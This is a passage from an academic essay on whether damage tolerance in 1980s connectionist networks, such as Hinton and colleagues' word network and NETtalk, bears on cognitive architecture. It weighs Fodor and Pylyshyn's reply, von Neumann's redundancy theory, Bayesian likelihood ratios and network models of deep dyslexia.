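Chapter 3 of the same volume, *Distributed Representations*, by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, reports a real damage experiment and sets explicit limits on what distributed representation explains. They preferred to view it as one way of implementing the symbolic schemes of cognitive psychology, such as networks of linked concepts or sets of rules, and wrote that it would be wrong to see it as an alternative to them. They added that it made some new basic operations available, among them recall by content and automatic generalisation. They also thought it was compatible with evidence that different brain regions do different jobs. Their representations were "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", which also describes what Lashley found for brightness discrimination.

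Their example is a network that converts the spelling of a word into its meaning. Spelling and meaning are related almost arbitrarily, so it seems natural to give each word a unit of its own. Hinton and colleagues instead let each intermediate unit respond to a whole set of words. An active unit supports every semantic feature that occurs in the meaning of any word in its set, and a feature turns on only if all the active units support it. The features of the correct word always pass this test. The chance that a wrong feature also passes is

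f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

where p is the proportion of words that have the feature, w is the number of words in each set, and u is the number of intermediate units that each word activates. If 1 per cent of words have the feature, each set contains 40 words and each word activates 10 units, f is about 1.3 in 100,000. Vague units can thus identify a word precisely in combination.

A network like this tolerates the loss of an intermediate unit better than the loss of a single connection. If a unit dies, the word activates nine units instead of ten. The thresholds adjust to the number of active units, so all the correct features still turn on, and f, the chance of a wrong feature, rises only to about 4 in 100,000. But if a connection from an active unit to a correct feature breaks, that feature gets input from only nine of the ten units it needs and stays off. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged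 the problem and suggested lowering the threshold and adding units to make up for the extra errors. By their formula, accepting nine inputs out of ten raises f about twentyfold, to 2.8 in 10,000. Having each word activate 13 units and accepting 12 inputs brings it back to about 1.2 in 100,000. The distributed network therefore needs about 30 per cent more active units to tolerate one broken connection.

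The simulation used a network that learned its own weights. It had 30 units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for semantic features. The feature units were connected to one another, which helped them settle into a familiar meaning. The network learned 20 three-letter strings, each paired with a randomly chosen meaning. After long training, it produced the complete correct meaning 99.9 per cent of the time.

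Removing any one intermediate unit typically made several words slightly less reliable without wiping out any single word. Hinton and colleagues cited Wood for similar effects in other distributed models. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and 83 of them were exactly the meaning of another word, because the feature units had settled into the wrong familiar pattern. Hinton and colleagues compared such errors with those of patients with deep dyslexia, who may read "peach" as "apricot".

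The experiment did not include a local network, but the result for one of the same size is easy to calculate. There were as many intermediate units as words, so a local network would give each word its own unit and have none left for copies. Losing one unit would remove one word in twenty, causing 500 errors in 10,000 tests. The distributed network made 140 errors, spread over several words. It was therefore more robust for its size, at least against the loss of one unit, though a larger local network could give each word two units.

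### Relearning after damage

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski ran a more revealing experiment on the same network and reported it in full in the seventh chapter. They added random noise to every connection to or from an intermediate unit, and correct responses fell from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. When they retrained the network, it improved much faster than it had from the same level of performance during its original training.

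Two sets of weights can therefore produce the same score even though one is much closer to a good solution. Partly trained weights are not yet in an arrangement that suits all 20 words. Damaged weights are such an arrangement plus noise, so removing the noise helps every word. This affects how to interpret older animal experiments, because Franz attributed the cats' quick relearning to a substitute part of the brain, whereas Hinton and Sejnowski's network relearned quickly with its original units and connections.

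In a further test they left a few of the words out of the retraining. Retraining the network on the other words also substantially reduced its error rate on the omitted ones. The meanings had been assigned at random, so the retrained words contained no information about what the omitted words meant.

The explanation lies in the shared weights, and a simplified case shows how it works. Take one output unit that simply adds up its weighted inputs, with weights that give the right answer for every word. Damage adds noise n to the weights. The error for a word whose pattern over the intermediate units is x is then

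error = n · x = Σⱼ nⱼxⱼ

Retraining on that word changes the weights only in the direction of x, and stops once it has removed the part of the noise that lies in that direction. If an omitted word's pattern overlaps with x, part of that word's error came from the noise just removed. With N intermediate units, random patterns and independent noise of equal size on each weight, retraining on m words leaves an omitted word with an average squared error of 1 − m/N times its value just after the damage. For 20 units and 15 retrained words, a quarter of the squared error remains. These figures describe the simplified case, whereas the actual network was nonlinear and its units behaved partly at random.

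In a local network, retraining one word would not change the connections that store the others. Hinton and colleagues therefore called the spontaneous recovery of unpractised items a "qualitative signature" of distributed representation. This recovery is better evidence than a gradual decline, because a network that stored scattered copies of separate memories would also decline gradually, but retraining some of those memories would not restore the rest.

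Recovery of unretrained associations is a sign that memories overlap, but a distributed network can lack it. In Anderson and colleagues' eight-unit example, the associations share their weights, but their input patterns are chosen to have no effect on one another, so retraining three of the associations after noise would do nothing for the fourth. The explanation also assumes that the damaged connections still exist and can return to their old values. A lesion that destroys connections permanently may leave much less to recover. To use the result as evidence about minds, a connectionist would have to find patients who regain unpractised words by practising unrelated ones, since practising related words could help for many other reasons.

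### The general claim

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) stated the argument most broadly in chapter 4 of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, where they listed features of the brain that had guided their models. One entry is headed "Graceful degradation with damage and information overload". They argued that no single neuron is essential to any cognitive operation. As more neural units in a region are destroyed, they wrote, performance deteriorates gradually and "there is no single critical point where performance breaks down". They added that the loss of performance roughly matches the amount of damage, and called this "a natural performance characteristic of PDP models".

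Their medical example was Alzheimer's disease, which causes widespread brain damage. For contrast, they asked the reader to imagine a computer with one broken instruction. Programs that never used the instruction would run normally, and any process that needed it would fail. This contrast is fair for an ordinary program running on one processor, but it doesn't cover symbolic systems built with backup copies or error-recovery routines.

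Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledged that the gradual decline applies within brain regions, which may themselves have fairly specific roles. They also acknowledged that their list of brain features rested on "rather global considerations", not on particular discoveries in neuroscience, and that their models were at best coarse approximations of the brain. Most of the models let one unit send both excitatory and inhibitory signals, as Hopfield's did, and treated all units as alike, although there may be hundreds of kinds of neuron.

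The claim still goes further than the volume's experiments. In one test, the word network lost 5 per cent of its intermediate units but only a little over 1 per cent of its accuracy, so the loss was not proportional to the damage. In another, noise at a reported level reduced its accuracy by about a third. Neither test measured accuracy all the way from slight damage to complete failure, so neither can rule out a critical point in between. Rumelhart and McClelland's heading also mentions information overload, but the passage under it deals only with damage, and work on Hopfield's network had already shown that overload can destroy every memory at once. The second volume applied similar ideas to patients in a model of amnesia.

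### NETtalk

NETtalk was the exception among these small networks. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described it in 1987 in *Parallel Networks That Learn to Pronounce English Text*. It had 309 units and 18,629 adjustable weights, counting thresholds. Its input was a window of seven characters that moved through the text one character at a time, and its output was the speech sound and stress for the middle character. Eighty of the units were hidden, meaning they connected only to other units in the network. Backpropagation set the weights. After training on a text of about a thousand words taken from a child's speech, NETtalk chose the right sound about 95 per cent of the time on that same text.

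Sejnowski and Rosenberg then added a random number to each weight. Numbers between −0.5 and +0.5 had little effect on performance, although the average weight was only about 0.8 in size. Performance fell gradually as the numbers got larger. After moderate damage, the network relearned much faster than it had originally learned from the same level of performance, as in Hinton and Sejnowski's experiment. NETtalk used a different learning method and its task had real regularities, so fast relearning was not limited to the word network or its random meanings.

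In NETtalk, a typical input strongly activated about a fifth of the hidden units and left most of the others nearly silent, so the representation was neither local nor fully distributed. The gradual decline under damage therefore occurred in a network that relied on a minority of its hidden units for any one input.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded from the noise test that if weight errors of about 0.25 do no harm, each weight needs only about four bits of precision. Like Hopfield's finding that a network can work with only the signs of its weights, this result concerns how accurately the weights have to be set. It is less informative about what happens when connections disappear, because small random errors tend to cancel out when a unit adds up many inputs, while the effects of losing a group of connections may not.

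As with Hopfield's network, the scoring method affected the results. NETtalk's score counted single sounds, while Hinton and colleagues counted a response as correct only if the whole meaning was right. If NETtalk's accuracy on sounds fell from 95 to 90 per cent, and its errors were independent, its accuracy on complete five-letter words would fall from 77 to 59 per cent.

### Size, damage and missing comparisons

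Some output units in the eight-unit example carry a large share of one or more answers, so losing a single unit can produce a dramatic and selective deficit. In a network with thousands of units, the same rules would usually give each unit a much smaller share, so Wood's large single-unit effects are poor evidence about brains. By the same reasoning, the word network's tolerance of a missing unit is more impressive because it had only 20 intermediate units.

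Bullinaria concludes that a network without separate modules shows only single dissociations if the experimenter avoids small-scale effects and controls for confounding factors, such as how often each item occurs in training. Damage then spares regular items, which follow a consistent pattern, more than irregular ones, and not the reverse. If the experimenter does not control for training frequency, general damage to a fully distributed network can produce a genuine double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

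Most of the damage was random. Bullinaria suggests diffuse damage, such as noise on all the weights, as a model of Alzheimer's disease, and focal damage, such as the removal of a group of neighbouring units, as a model of stroke. Hinton and Sejnowski's noise and the noise in NETtalk were both diffuse. That fits Rumelhart and McClelland's example of Alzheimer's disease, but much of the classic evidence about the brain, including Lashley's, comes from focal lesions. The researchers also did not use these tests to look for the set of weights whose loss would do the most harm. In the eight-unit example, losing four input units chosen at random makes two items indistinguishable about 9 per cent of the time, but losing four chosen deliberately can do so every time.

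The comparison with other designs was the least developed part of the case. The Jets and Sharks network tolerated bad cues even though it used only one unit per person. Hinton and colleagues did not calculate how a local network the same size as their word network would perform. The calculation favors the word network, but only because a local network of that size has no room for backup copies. None of the researchers built a symbolic program with the same amount of memory, gave it backups and damaged it in the same way.

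Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, rejected both one neuron per concept and fully distributed, hologram-like storage, and argued for a compact code closer to the first. If a concept had a small group of units to itself, losing one of them would weaken the concept without deleting it. Measuring only how gradually performance fell could not easily distinguish such a code from a fully distributed one, but Hinton and Sejnowski's test with omitted words could, provided that the groups did not overlap.

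## Logical analysis: whether damage tolerance bears on cognitive architecture

Nobody had compared the small networks of the 1980s with a symbolic program built to survive damage. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, defended classical architectures, which apply rules to structured symbols. If they were right, such a comparison would reveal little about how people think.

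### The implementation reply

Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn devoted most of their paper to arguing that classical theories explain this, because the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order, and that connectionist theories do not. They turned to the reasons people gave for preferring networks only in the last part.

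Fodor and Pylyshyn's answer depends on how they defined levels. A level is cognitive if its states represent something in the world, and a theory of cognitive architecture describes the basic operations on those states. Whatever physically carries the states belongs to the implementation level. To test whether a claim concerns only implementation, they suggested asking whether it is also true of the hardware of a conventional computer such as the VAX, a common machine of the time. Most programs on a VAX ran one step at a time, even though almost the whole device was electrically active at once. Parallel activity in the brain therefore doesn't prove that thinking is parallel.

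Fodor and Pylyshyn listed damage and graceful degradation as separate complaints against classical models, and replied to each. The complaint about damage and noise was the familiar one that computers are fragile, whereas brains lose ability gradually. The complaint they called "failure to display graceful degradation" concerned task tolerance, the ability to cope with unfamiliar or half-understood tasks.

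Fodor and Pylyshyn called the issue of damage resistance "so obviously a matter of implementation that it should hardly arise" in debates about cognitive theories. They granted that one kind of damage resistance seems incompatible with keeping each item in one place, and that many connectionist models spread a representation over groups of units. But units are elements of a mathematical model, and unless each has its own place in the brain, a pattern over a thousand units could occupy a tiny area of tissue, where one small injury could destroy all of it. Only physical spread protects a memory against a local injury, and a classical system can have this protection too if its memory registers distribute their contents over space. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested optical or chemical storage, or registers built out of connectionist networks, and added that the old ferrite-core memories already distributed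 their contents this way.

The point about units is sound, because none of the networks in the PDP volumes specified where its units would sit in brain tissue. Their tolerance of missing units therefore does not by itself predict how a brain would respond to a stroke. Fodor and Pylyshyn also noted that a system that resists one kind of damage need not resist others. For example, a memory that survives the loss of a small region may still fail if the voltage changes.

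The point about registers is incomplete, because protecting a symbol requires redundancy as well as distance between its parts. A ferrite-core memory kept each bit in its own magnetic ring. If ten rings hold a ten-bit symbol with no redundancy, losing any one ring can corrupt the symbol, however far apart the rings are.

### Unfamiliar tasks

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied more cautiously to the argument from task tolerance. That argument was that a person who cannot do a task perfectly usually does something reasonable, while a program that finds no matching rule usually does nothing. They answered that classical architecture does not require programs to fail this way. Rules could become active to the degree that their conditions hold, and several could jointly influence the outcome. Practical expert systems of the period already weighted rules by probability.

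They then conceded, as they did not in their reply on damage, that failure on unfamiliar tasks might be a real limit of existing models, or even of existing approaches to designing intelligent systems. They suspected that the programs were not sophisticated enough to find a way forward when their few methods ran out. They named two possible remedies. One was Allen Newell's hierarchy of weak methods, which are general search strategies for problems where special knowledge is lacking. The other was universal subgoaling, in which a system that gets stuck makes getting unstuck its next goal. They claimed only that nobody had shown that such methods could not, in principle, solve the problem.

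They also turned the complaint back on connectionist models of the day, which they wrote were "every bit as graceless" in their failures. One model, by McClelland and Kawamoto, failed unnaturally when it received incomplete information. On both accounts, then, task tolerance is a question about cognition. How a system responds to a task it only partly understands depends on what it knows and how it uses that knowledge, and changing the storage medium will not produce a sensible response that the system has no way to work out.

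### Three copies and a vote

A simple symbolic memory shows what redundancy can do. Suppose that a computer stores every bit in three places and reads it by majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the vote is wrong when at least two copies are wrong:

P(vote wrong) = 3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³

With η = 0.05 this comes to 0.00725, about a seventh of the error rate of a single copy. The benefit matters more for whole symbols. A ten-bit symbol has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one error with one copy of each bit, and a 7 per cent chance with three.

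| Chance that one copy is wrong | Chance that the vote is wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% |
| 50% | 50% |

The error rate rises smoothly, with no point at which the memory suddenly collapses, even though each symbol has its own locations.

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, which is less likely when they are close together. Suppose the three copies lie side by side, and there is a 3 per cent chance that one injury destroys them all. The computer then has to guess, and half its guesses are wrong. This adds errors at a rate of 1.5 per cent, twice the rate from independent failures.

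Copies also need active maintenance, because information stored in unreliable parts decays (Gács 1986). Suppose a computer stores three copies of a bit, and each copy has a 5 per cent chance of flipping in every period. If the computer waits ten periods before taking a majority vote, the vote will be wrong 25 per cent of the time. If it takes a vote after each period and rewrites all three copies with the result, the error rate after ten periods is about 7 per cent. A brain that relied on copies would also need some process to correct them.

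### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The formula for the vote comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in 1952. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, deals with a harder problem than storage, because a machine that computes depends on voting devices that can also fail.

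If the voting device itself errs with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The result can never be more reliable than the last device in the chain. Repeated voting helps only if ε, the failure rate of each device, is below one sixth. At higher rates, errors build up until the output is no better than chance. When ε is below one sixth, the final error rate settles slightly above ε. For example, devices that fail 8 per cent of the time give a final error rate of about 10 per cent.

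To protect a whole computation this way, von Neumann's construction roughly triples the number of parts for each additional step in the longest chain of operations, so a chain of ten steps would multiply them by about 59,000. The proof also requires parts that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical and proposed another, multiplexing.

In a multiplexed machine, a bundle of N lines carries each message. The message is "yes" if nearly all the lines are active and "no" if nearly all are silent. Some devices carry out the logical operations, which tend to increase the share of lines in the wrong state. Others restore the bundle by shuffling its lines into groups of three and taking a majority vote in each group. If 20 per cent of the lines are wrong and the voting devices are perfect, one round of restoration reduces the share to 10.4 per cent, a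 second to 3 per cent and a third to 0.3 per cent. The lines must be shuffled because the votes help only if the errors in each group are independent.

A multiplexed machine applies the same logical rules as the original, but no single line is essential to any message. Fodor and Pylyshyn needed this kind of system, which performs classical computation on distributed hardware, and it had been in print for more than thirty years. Engineers had also worked on the simpler problem of storage, as in *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968). Step 3 of the connectionist argument, the claim that symbolic systems do not degrade gracefully, is therefore true of ordinary programs on ordinary machines but false as a general statement.

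It is unclear whether a brain could work like this. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result, because acceptable reliability required better neurons than a real brain could be expected to have. Gács adds that reliable computation with unreliable parts has to be massively parallel. So a symbolic machine that tolerated faults as well as a brain does would have hardware with some of the features that connectionists cite in favour of their models.

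### Chater and Oaksford's answer

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They distinguished two meanings of "independent of implementation". The first is that a program can be specified without mentioning the machine, which is true of any computer program. The second is that the machine has no effect on what the program does, which nobody believes. Pylyshyn himself had written that implementation affects a system's reliability and its response to damage. If psychologists want to explain how people perform, including how they fail, they need to know about the machine.

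On damage, they distinguished arbitrary codes from codes that reflect meaning. In an arbitrary code, the pattern for "peach" is no more like the pattern for "apricot" than the pattern for "hammer". They argued that spreading such a pattern over many places is like storing one piece of information many times. It protects the item, but damage that gets past the protection is catastrophic. If similar things have similar patterns, a system that can no longer recover "peach" will tend to produce "apricot". Unlike copying, which only makes errors rarer, such a code also lets us predict which errors will occur.

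Chater and Oaksford made a related point about incomplete input. If a network has learned one response to pattern A and another to pattern B, an input halfway between them produces a blend of the two responses. They counted this as partial matching of rules, one of the abilities that classical programs lacked. Hopfield had treated the same behaviour in linear networks as a defect because the blend is usually meaningless. Whether a blend is useful depends on how the responses are encoded, since blending two similar movements may produce a usable movement, but blending two arbitrary names does not produce a name.

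Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a classical system could in principle be fast, tolerate damage and cope with imperfect input. Chater and Oaksford's last demand was to see a single system that did all three. Such systems would have obvious commercial value, so if they were easy to build, Chater and Oaksford wrote, "we would be running PROLOG on them" (PROLOG is a programming language based on logic).

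This demand is easy to meet for memory, since keeping three copies takes three times the hardware. It is harder to meet for computation, where von Neumann's first construction required an impractical amount of hardware and his second needed large bundles of lines. But the demand applies to connectionists too, and in 1990 they had no single network that both tolerated damage and reasoned as well as the symbolic programs it was meant to replace.

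### Peach and apricot in six bits

A small example can test the claim about errors. Suppose a memory stores four words as six-bit patterns, using one of two codes. One code reflects meaning, with four bits for the category and two for the item. The other is arbitrary, and any two of its patterns differ in exactly four places.

| Word | Code that reflects meaning | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| peach | 111110 | 000000 |
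| apricot | 111101 | 111100 |
| hammer | 000010 | 110011 |
| chisel | 000001 | 001111 |

Suppose damage flips each bit with a probability of 20 per cent, and the memory returns the word whose pattern is closest to the damaged pattern, breaking ties at random. The next table gives the responses when the correct word is "peach".

| Response | Code that reflects meaning | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
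| peach | 71.7% | 77.8% |
| apricot | 17.9% | 7.4% |
| hammer | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| chisel | 2.1% | 7.4% |

Chater and Oaksford were right about the kind of error. With the code that reflects meaning, 63 per cent of the errors are "apricot", compared with a third for the arbitrary code. But the arbitrary code produces fewer errors overall, because a code that reflects meaning has to give similar things similar patterns, which are easier to confuse. Semantic errors are therefore poor evidence that a system tolerates damage especially well.

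The claim that damage to an arbitrary code is catastrophic is also too strong. It is true of individual errors, since the wrong answer is unrelated to the right one, but accuracy averaged over many words still declines gradually.

A more serious difficulty for the connectionist is that the example involves no neural network. A conventional program can store both sets of patterns in a table and search for the closest match. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that classical theorists had analysed concepts into finer features in fields from phonetics to the study of word meanings, and that such features favour neither side. A classical memory that stored "peach" as a list of features would also tend to return "apricot" when damaged. The errors are therefore evidence about the code rather than the architecture, since either architecture can use either code.

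The example also counts against Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In the code that reflects meaning, the first four bits represent a fact about the world, namely that a peach is a fruit. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition, a level is cognitive if its states represent the world. So if patients' errors show which features their memories use, damage has revealed something about cognition. Even if damage tolerance belongs to the implementation level, some of what we can learn from damage may not.

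### Tolerance in networks with local representations

The argument has a similar weakness within connectionism, because a network does not need distributed representations to survive damage. Feldman considered the usual objection to storing each concept in one neuron, that about 100,000 neurons die every day. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, so a person would lose about 2.5 per cent of them in seventy years, and the same share of concepts if each had only one neuron. Feldman proposed giving each concept three or five neurons some distance apart, so that theories that assume one unit per concept could otherwise stay the same. With three neurons per concept, and independent deaths, only about one concept in 60,000 would lose all its neurons over the same period.

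Feldman did reject one neuron per concept, but for a different reason: there are too few neurons. Suppose that vision distinguishes ten values on each of six properties, such as orientation, colour and depth. That makes a million combinations at each point of the image, so an image of a million points would need a trillion neurons for early vision alone. Feldman also objected to fully distributed storage. If every concept is a pattern over all the units, two concepts that are active together garble each other. Willshaw had calculated that a distributed memory works reliably only if few units are active for each pattern, and Feldman put the number at about 20 for a network of a million. Feldman's preferred compromise needs a similar number. It is a compact code with backups, in which units respond to overlapping ranges of features and several together identify a concept. Codes between the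 two extremes are hard to tell apart by counting how many units they can lose.

Later writers extended the point beyond neuron death. Page (2000), in *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, defended localist models, meaning models that contain local representations, with or without distributed ones. Page proposed a general localist model with many of the properties that had made fully distributed models popular.

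Berkeley (1997), in *Some Myths of Connectionism*, applied similar reasoning to systems that are not networks. He was writing for philosophers, who he thought repeated connectionist claims without the researchers' qualifications. One of these claims was that connectionist systems are preferable because they degrade gracefully, by which he meant that they cope with imperfect input. Berkeley replied that many symbolic programs lacked this ability at the time, but that this was only prima facie evidence, because somebody might give it to them at any moment. He cited truth maintenance systems, which are symbolic programs that can reason effectively from incomplete information. He thought the claim about damage failed for much the same reasons.

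Berkeley also reported, for another purpose, that one neuron's activity usually moves another only 1 to 5 per cent of the way to firing, though there are important exceptions. In small artificial networks, a single unit can have a large effect on the next layer. If most neurons have such weak influence, the death of one will usually make little difference to its neighbours, whatever code the brain uses, and this alone may explain some of the brain's tolerance of damage.

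### Smolensky's intermediate level

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks are either theories of thought, in which case they fail to explain its structure, or theories of how the brain implements symbols. The connectionist Paul Smolensky rejected this choice. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he proposed a level between classical symbols and biological neurons. At this "subconceptual" level, each unit stands for a feature finer than any concept people consciously use, and a concept such as coffee is a pattern over many units.

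Smolensky compared the relation between symbolic rules and network units to that between classical and quantum mechanics. In his view, symbolic rules describe intuitive thinking approximately, as Newton's laws describe the motion of a ball, but exact laws exist only for the units. If so, networks don't merely implement symbolic programs, since an implementation in that sense carries out its program exactly. He objected equally to welcoming networks as fast, fault-tolerant hardware for ordinary AI, because he thought this ignored their challenge to the symbolic approach.

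Smolensky agreed that subconceptual units are not neurons. In a table comparing his networks with the cortex, he noted that neurons have positions in space and units do not. He therefore could not use the loss of a unit to model the loss of a particular piece of tissue, and to that extent Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection stands. He still thought damage experiments on NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English, were valuable, even if NETtalk resembled neither the brain nor human psychology. In his view, they gave clues to how all complex systems of this type degrade, and the same principles would later apply to more realistic ones.

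That is a reason to study damaged networks, but it is evidence about minds only if the principles differ from those of a symbolic system with backups. If symbolic rules are only approximations, as Smolensky held, the difference might show in behaviour that no deleted rule or missing symbol would explain, because damage alters the features underneath. He did not develop such a test. He presented the article as a statement of what connectionists should claim, and said he was not arguing for its scientific merit. He also thought it far from clear that connectionist models could handle high-level thinking.

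### How much the evidence is worth

All these disputes turn on how well a piece of evidence separates two hypotheses. Let C be the hypothesis that minds work like connectionist networks, S the hypothesis that they work like classical symbol systems, and E the evidence. Probability theory gives

P(C | E) / P(S | E) = [P(C) / P(S)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | S)]

The left side is the odds on C after seeing the evidence. It equals the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under C divided by its probability under S. Even if C makes the evidence highly probable, the odds do not change if S makes it equally probable, because the ratio is then 1.

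To illustrate with bare tolerance alone, suppose a connectionist brain would lose ability gradually with a probability of 0.95. If classical systems were as fragile as step 3 claims, the probability under S might be 0.05. The ratio would then be 19, and someone who began with even odds would become 95 per cent confident in C. But brains lose cells throughout life, so natural selection would favour backups in a symbolic brain too. If that raises the probability under S to 0.8, the ratio drops to about 1.2, and confidence in C rises only from 50 to 54 per cent. Von Neumann's work weakened the argument this much without showing anything about real brains.

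A specific pattern of errors can be stronger evidence. Suppose a damaged memory makes 20 errors, 13 of which are words from the same category as the correct word. In the six-bit example, each error has a 63 per cent chance of falling in the right category if the code reflects meaning, and a 33 per cent chance if it is arbitrary. The probability of exactly 13 such errors is 0.18 for the code that reflects meaning and 0.0028 for the arbitrary code.

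| Evidence | Version of the classical hypothesis | Probability under C | Probability under S | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | no backups | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Gradual decline | with backups | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 13 of 20 errors in category | arbitrary code | 0.18 | 0.0028 | 64 |
| 13 of 20 errors in category | either code, equally likely | 0.18 | 0.092 | 2.0 |
| 13 of 20 errors in category | code that reflects meaning | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |

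Twenty errors are strong evidence against a classical system with an arbitrary code, but no evidence against one whose code reflects meaning. The fourth row describes a classical theorist who has not chosen a code. Such a theorist can accommodate any result, but has divided probability among the possible results, and so gave the observed one half the probability that a rival who predicted it did. This justifies Chater and Oaksford's practical demand better than the remark about PROLOG does. A working classical system would have a definite code and storage medium, so it would make predictions about damage that could be wrong.

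The same reasoning applies to the recovery of unpractised words in Hinton and Sejnowski's retrained network, which separate copies would not produce. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that the difference between local and distributed networks would usually matter little for their purposes. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, observed that their brief remarks on distributed networks cover only symbols that occupy separate groups of units, and leave out patterns that overlap. Lormand's concern was the structure of thought, but overlap also produces the recovery of unpractised words. A classical theorist could still explain such recovery in a patient by building the registers out of connectionist networks, as Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed. That version would predict the recovery as well as a purely connectionist theory does, but the theorist would need a reason other than the recovery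 to choose it.

Connectionists have the same freedom, with the same drawback. In the table, C is assumed to use a code that reflects meaning, but a network can store arbitrary patterns just as easily, and Hopfield's network stored random ones. A modeller who chooses the features after seeing which words patients confuse has not predicted the confusions. Modellers can claim the ratio of 64 only if they fixed the code on other grounds before looking at the errors.

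## Clinical comparison: damaged small networks and patients with brain injury

Almost any system with backups can decline gradually when damaged, so from around 1990 connectionists tried a stricter comparison. They looked for damaged networks that lost ability gradually and also made the same kinds of mistakes as patients, in the same combinations. Clinical cases are also relevant to step 1 of the argument, the claim that brains degrade gracefully, because some patients lose an ability almost completely after a modest injury.

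### Deep dyslexia

A person with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury, may look at the word "river" and say "ocean". Plaut and Shallice (1993) report in *Deep Dyslexia* that most patients who make such semantic errors also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals", and mixed errors, such as reading "shirt" as "skirt". They also cannot sound out invented words, and they read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract ones such as "justice".

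Psychologists at the time usually drew reading as a diagram of boxes and arrows, with separate boxes for recognising a string of letters, finding its meaning and finding its pronunciation. Damage near the meaning box explains errors of meaning such as "ocean", and damage at an earlier stage explains visual errors such as "sandals". The diagrams did not explain why the two problems should nearly always occur together. The brain areas involved may be neighbours, so that one stroke tends to damage both, but that would not explain the mixed errors. Another theory was that these patients read with the right hemisphere, but one patient with many of the symptoms lost all ability to read after a second stroke in the left hemisphere.

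### A network with forty words

Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice (1991) tried to explain the combination with a larger version of the word network that Hinton had damaged in the 1980s. As Plaut and Shallice describe it, the network had four groups of units:

- 28 letter units, each for one letter in one position
- 40 intermediate units
- 68 meaning units, each for a feature such as "has legs" or "found on farms"
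- 60 clean-up units, which received signals from the meaning units and sent signals back to them

Activity passed from the letters through the intermediate units to the meaning units, and then circulated between the meaning and clean-up units. Some closely related meaning units also had direct links to each other. Hinton and Shallice included only a quarter of the possible connections between groups, which left about 3,300 in all.

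The network learned 40 words of three or four letters, eight from each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. A typical word had 15 of the 68 features. Words in the same category tended to share features, but a word's spelling did not predict its meaning. The network updated its units seven times for each word, and backpropagation adjusted the weights to make the meaning correct over the last three updates. After about 1,000 passes through the list, every meaning unit came within 0.1 of its correct value.

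Hinton and Shallice then damaged the network by removing random units from a group, removing random connections between two groups, or adding noise to the weights. A damaged network rarely produces an exact meaning, so they needed a rule for what counted as a response. They measured the similarity of two patterns by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for patterns with the same proportions and 0 for patterns with no active units in common. They took the word whose meaning was closest to the output as the response if its cosine was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than that of the next closest word. Otherwise they recorded no response.

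They sorted the errors into four types. The table's last column shows the mix of types that random guessing would produce, calculated from the proportions of similar word pairs that Plaut and Shallice report.

| Type of error | Example | Share of errors if random |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | "cat" read as "cot" | 30% |
| Semantic only | "cat" read as "dog" | 12% |
| Both | "cat" read as "rat" | 6% |
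| Unrelated | "cat" read as "mug" | 52% |

Almost every kind of lesion produced a higher ratio of visual, semantic and mixed errors to unrelated errors than guessing would. The exception was the removal of connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which was the damage the network tolerated best. Lesions close to the letter units caused more visual errors, and lesions close to the meaning units caused more semantic errors. But even damage confined to the clean-up loop caused visual errors above the chance rate.

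Mixed errors need a separate test, because a visual error can resemble the correct word in meaning by luck. If visual and semantic errors arose independently, the expected number of mixed errors would be

M = V × s / (1 − s) + S × v / (1 − v)

where V and S are the numbers of purely visual and purely semantic errors, v = 0.36 is the chance that two different words from the list look similar, and s = 0.18 is the chance that they are similar in meaning. Ten errors of each pure type should come with about eight mixed ones. For all but one type of lesion, the network made more mixed errors than the formula allows. Studies of two patients had found the same excess.

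The network also retained more than its responses showed. When Hinton and Shallice removed every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network gave the right word 40 per cent of the time. When it gave no response, its output was still closest to the correct category in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Similarly, many patients with deep dyslexia can tell real words from invented ones even when they cannot read the words aloud.

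### Why one lesion causes two kinds of error

The clean-up loop gives the network an attractor for each of the 40 meanings. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting patterns from which the network settles into that meaning. "Cat" and "cot" have similar spellings, so their letters produce similar starting patterns in the part of the network that represents meaning. The loop then brings the network to a different meaning for each word, because the two starting patterns lie in different basins.

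Damage to the loop moves the boundaries between basins. The starting point for "cat" may then fall into the basin for "cot", which causes a visual error. If the damage instead shifts the starting point or distorts the settling, the network may end up at a neighbouring meaning such as "dog". The basins have to suit both the spellings and the meanings, so a lesion in one place can cause both visual and semantic errors.

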